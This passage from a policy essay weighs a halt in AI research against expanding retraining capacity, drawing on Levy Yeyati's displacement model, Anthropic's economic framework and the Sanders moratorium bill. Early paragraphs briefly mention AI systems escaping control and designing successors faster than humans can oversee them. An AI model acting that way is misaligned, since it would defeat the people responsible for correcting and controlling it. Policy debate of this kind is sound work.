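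Many people inside the industry also give safety as their reason. In July, staff at several AI companies asked the American government to support international tools for pacing development, although Fortune (2026) reports that they were not asking any company to slow down yet. They were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them.

Better retraining would not prevent AI from escaping control or helping someone build a weapon, so a person who wants a pause for those reasons can accept the fifth premise and still support one. A regulator could also approve a model as safe even if it would put a million clerks out of work.

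Critics of a pause often answer only one of the two cases. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* that badly designed tests explain most of the escapes, and that defenders against cyberattacks need the best models. He sees the new viruses as good news because they killed bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus. None of this concerns layoffs, but his list of what would be lost in a pause does bear on the jobs argument, because it includes progress in medicine, farming and public services.

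### What AI companies propose

Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework in June that sorts policies by how high unemployment rises. The company describes its aim as buying time. At about 5 percent unemployment, the framework favours measures that would help the labour market adjust, such as training tied to employers and federal money for states that make licensed occupations easier to enter. About 24 percent of American workers hold a licence or certificate, so licensing could block many routes into new work. Anthropic also suggests tax credits for firms that move staff into substantially different roles when they adopt AI, but warns that the credits can prop up unproductive firms.

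If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would support rules and incentives to control how fast firms displace workers. It says these must apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Anthropic's earlier list of ideas included taxes on automation. The framework assumes that AI research will keep progressing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents the framework alongside a separate safety proposal, which would give the government power to block dangerous deployments.

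An AI developer has an interest in policies that leave its research alone, but limits on how fast employers replace workers would reduce its sales, so the framework isn't purely self-serving. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately called for incentives to slow displacement, and for a basic income if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. Fortune (2026) reports that he would pay for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. According to Brookings, OpenAI has described a public wealth fund that would hold stakes in AI companies, without endorsing specific proposals.

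A government that waited until unemployment reached 10 percent to draft rules on the pace of displacement would probably finish after layoffs had peaked. That threshold would also come too late for longer benefits. On Levy Yeyati's faster path, with his central value for the labour market's capacity to adjust, unemployment would take roughly a year and three quarters to rise from 4 to 10 percent, if everyone waiting for new work counted as unemployed. Layoffs would peak about five months later. To act in time, the government would have to pass the rules in advance and let them take effect automatically.

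Anthropic has also committed $350 million to research on economic policy and a fellowship programme for people early in their careers. At Project Quest's cost of about $10,500 a person, that sum would train about 33,000 people, fewer than the number of dislocated workers who already receive public training in a year. The framework covers only AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, so it does not address the much more capable systems that worry advocates of a halt.

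### Comparing a halt with extra capacity

No published model seems to compare halting AI research with increasing labour markets' capacity to adjust. Levy Yeyati's model covers only how fast firms adopt AI. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that slower technical progress would have slightly lowered welfare, but their estimate is for older technology.

Levy Yeyati's sensitivity tests allow a rough comparison. A halt in research should lower the share of work that AI can eventually do, and he gives results for a share of 25 percent as well as his usual 35. The next table compares the 25 percent case with doubled capacity, on the faster path in a workforce of ten million. It assumes that productivity rises in proportion to the work automated.

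| | Central case | Doubled capacity | Research halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work eventually automated | 35 percent | 35 percent | 25 percent |
| Workers still to be displaced | 3.15 million | 3.15 million | 2.25 million |
| Displacement at the peak, per year | 875,000 | 875,000 | 625,000 |
| Most placements possible per year | 262,500 | 525,000 | 262,500 |
| Break-even gain, welfare | 7.2 percent | 3.4 percent | 3.8 percent |
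| Gain in the low OECD scenario | 4.1 percent | 4.1 percent | 2.9 percent |

The two policies lower the break-even gain by almost the same amount, but the halt also reduces the productivity gain. In the low OECD scenario, the faster path is worthwhile with doubled capacity but not with the halt. However, the halt means that 900,000 fewer people ever have to find new work, a benefit to workers that doubling capacity cannot provide.

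The 25 percent figure is an illustration, since nobody knows how much work today's models could do if every firm used them fully. If a halt lowered the eventual share only from 35 to 33 percent, its benefits would be much smaller. Levy Yeyati also cautions that his sources do not estimate the productivity gain and the amount of automation together.

### Why a halt might save few jobs

Existing models could displace many workers even if AI research stopped now. Most people do not yet use AI for most of their tasks, so employers could still adopt it much more widely. A halt would have to limit automation to 10.5 percent of work to bring peak displacement on the faster path down to the level of the slower one. Bowden cites a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which estimated that AI could replace more than 11 percent of American jobs, and laboratories have released better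 models since. A halt might even speed up adoption for a while, because firms would no longer have a reason to wait for better models.

If, instead, a halt somehow delayed the whole transition by five years but changed nothing else about it, the present value of its net benefit or net harm would be 18 percent smaller at Levy Yeyati's discount rate of 4 percent. Displaced workers would still wait just as long for new jobs, because the same number of people would be looking for work at once, only five years later.

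Spreading out layoffs shortens the wait for new work. Levy Yeyati estimates that delaying one worker's displacement by five years from the peak of the slower displacement path he models reduces the total cost to society by 1.29 years of average earnings, or about $77,000 if average earnings are $60,000. A firm that would gain less than this by automating the job five years early, and that pays none of the cost to workers, should wait. Policies that slow adoption can delay the automation of particular jobs, which a halt in research cannot do.

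The benefits of a halt also depend on other countries. According to Sanders's bill, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would both support slowing down if others did too. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a moderate Democrat concerned about competition with China, wants the United States to keep building data centres (Guggenheim 2026, *AI & Tech Brief*). If one country stopped research alone, its firms could buy better AI from abroad and replace the same workers. If the government blocked those purchases, the country's exporters might lose customers to foreign rivals using the better AI.

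The moratorium bill is meant to deal with this by banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the sponsors' press release, presents the ban as a way to stop a race to eliminate jobs. The ban could slow AI development in countries that depend on American hardware, but it would also give them a reason to make their own. By contrast, a country that helps its workers adjust, for example by training more nurses and helping people move to where the jobs are, benefits even if no other country does the same.

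### Where the case for capacity is weak

How much capacity a country needs to absorb displaced workers depends on which forecast is right. In July Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Guggenheim that AI could definitely do 10 percent of jobs within ten years. If firms automated all of them, they would displace an average of about 1.7 million American workers a year, or 1 percent of the workforce. That is below Levy Yeyati's central estimate of capacity, 2.6 percent, so better retraining might be enough. The figure from Sanders's staff implies displacement of about ten million workers a year, or nearly 6 percent, more than twice that capacity. No training programme has ever grown fast enough to close such a gap.

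A pause could also provide the years needed to build capacity. Suppose it held back displacement for five years. If capacity grew by 5 percent a year in that time, it would end up 28 percent higher, and the break-even gain would fall from 7.2 to about 6 percent. With growth of 15 percent a year, capacity would double and the break-even gain would fall to 3.4 percent. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, told Axios, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He was thinking of energy supplies for data centres, but the question also applies to jobs.

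Governments may have some time to help workers adjust even without a pause in AI research. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists expect AI displacement to have a larger effect only after 2027. A government that trusted this forecast could start expanding training now, but would have little more than a year before the effect grew.

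A pause could also help by letting investment catch up with automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, a sudden jump from 61 to 70 percent of tasks automated lowers wages until the economy has 20 percent more capital. If automation then stopped and capital grew by 3 percent a year, wages would take about six years to recover, or about 19 years after a jump to 80 percent. Retraining does not speed up this recovery. However, the model does not distinguish between research and use, so the pause would have to stop firms from automating more tasks, not just laboratories from improving AI.

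Advocates of a pause can also appeal to uncertainty. A country that waits can still have most of the productivity gain later, while a worker who leaves the labour force at 50 may never return. Suppose a one-year pause costs 0.5 percent of a year's output, and prevents harm worth 4 percent of output if AI would displace workers quickly and none if it would not. On average, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of fast displacement is above one in eight. But it prevents the harm only if existing models would not cause it anyway, or if the government uses the year to prepare. Some losses from waiting are also permanent, such as the deaths of patients whom a delayed treatment would have saved.

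A more serious problem for capacity is that better models can remove the jobs that displaced workers would move into. Suppose an economy can place 2.6 percent of its workforce in new work each year, and 60 percent of those placements are in office jobs. If a new model halves office vacancies, total capacity drops by 30 percent, even if no college or job centre closes. Every other route would have to place 75 percent more people to make up the loss. Research can therefore displace more workers while reducing the number the economy can place. Levy Yeyati's model does not include this effect, so the table above probably understates the benefit of a halt.

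Anthropic accepts that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, realistic combinations of retraining, job matching and help with moving may not restore full employment. It says policymakers would then have to consider the pace of AI's rollout.

Governments have also promised help before and delivered too little. Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, spoke at a press conference with Sanders and compared AI with the North American Free Trade Agreement and its "false promises of shared prosperity". The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance gives workers good reason for distrust. A government can promise to build capacity later without spending anything now, but the layoffs that the promise makes acceptable may start at once.

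The data centre bill can be read as an answer to this distrust. Companies that want to build data centres would first have to support laws to protect workers, which gives the industry a reason to want adjustment policies. Businesses had no such reason under the trade agreements. But the safeguard is weak, because the same Congress would decide whether a law met the conditions, and a later Congress could lift the moratorium and then cut the funding for workers. Spending that rises automatically with layoffs would commit a government more firmly, without stopping construction.

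### Slowing adoption while capacity grows

The view that building capacity is better than slowing technology rests mainly on Levy Yeyati's February finding that capacity and speed are complements. He concluded that the usual instinct to protect workers by slowing technology is backwards.

If capacity and speed are complements, capacity and slowing are partial substitutes, so the less developed a country's retraining system is, the more it needs to slow adoption. In the same paper, the market adopts AI much faster than is optimal, so a government following this argument would hold adoption back at first and relax the limits as capacity grew. Levy Yeyati says that governments need to set adoption speed and capacity together. He adds that institutions built before displacement peaks work far better than those built in response, because workers are most likely to give up when crowding is worst.

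The length of such a slowdown depends on how fast capacity can grow. If a country can place 1.3 percent of its workforce a year and adds 0.3 percentage points each year, it reaches Levy Yeyati's central capacity after a little over four years. In the November version of the paper, extra capacity at first strengthens the case for slower adoption in countries that start below about 1.3 percent, so they could not relax their limits as soon as the first new training places opened.

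The measures he suggests for influencing speed include rules on who is liable for AI's mistakes, standards for particular industries and the timing of government purchases. None would restrict laboratories. Firms can also reduce the number of workers who need public help by retraining their own staff. On the faster path, they would have to retrain 70 percent of displaced workers to cut the peak number needing other help to that of the slower path. That is far more than firms retrain now, and it works only if they have other jobs to offer.

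AI research still matters in this plan, because the February paper also finds that the best speed of adoption is lower when AI will eventually automate more work. A government that relies on retraining instead of halting research would therefore have to keep expanding its retraining system as models improve, or slow adoption further.
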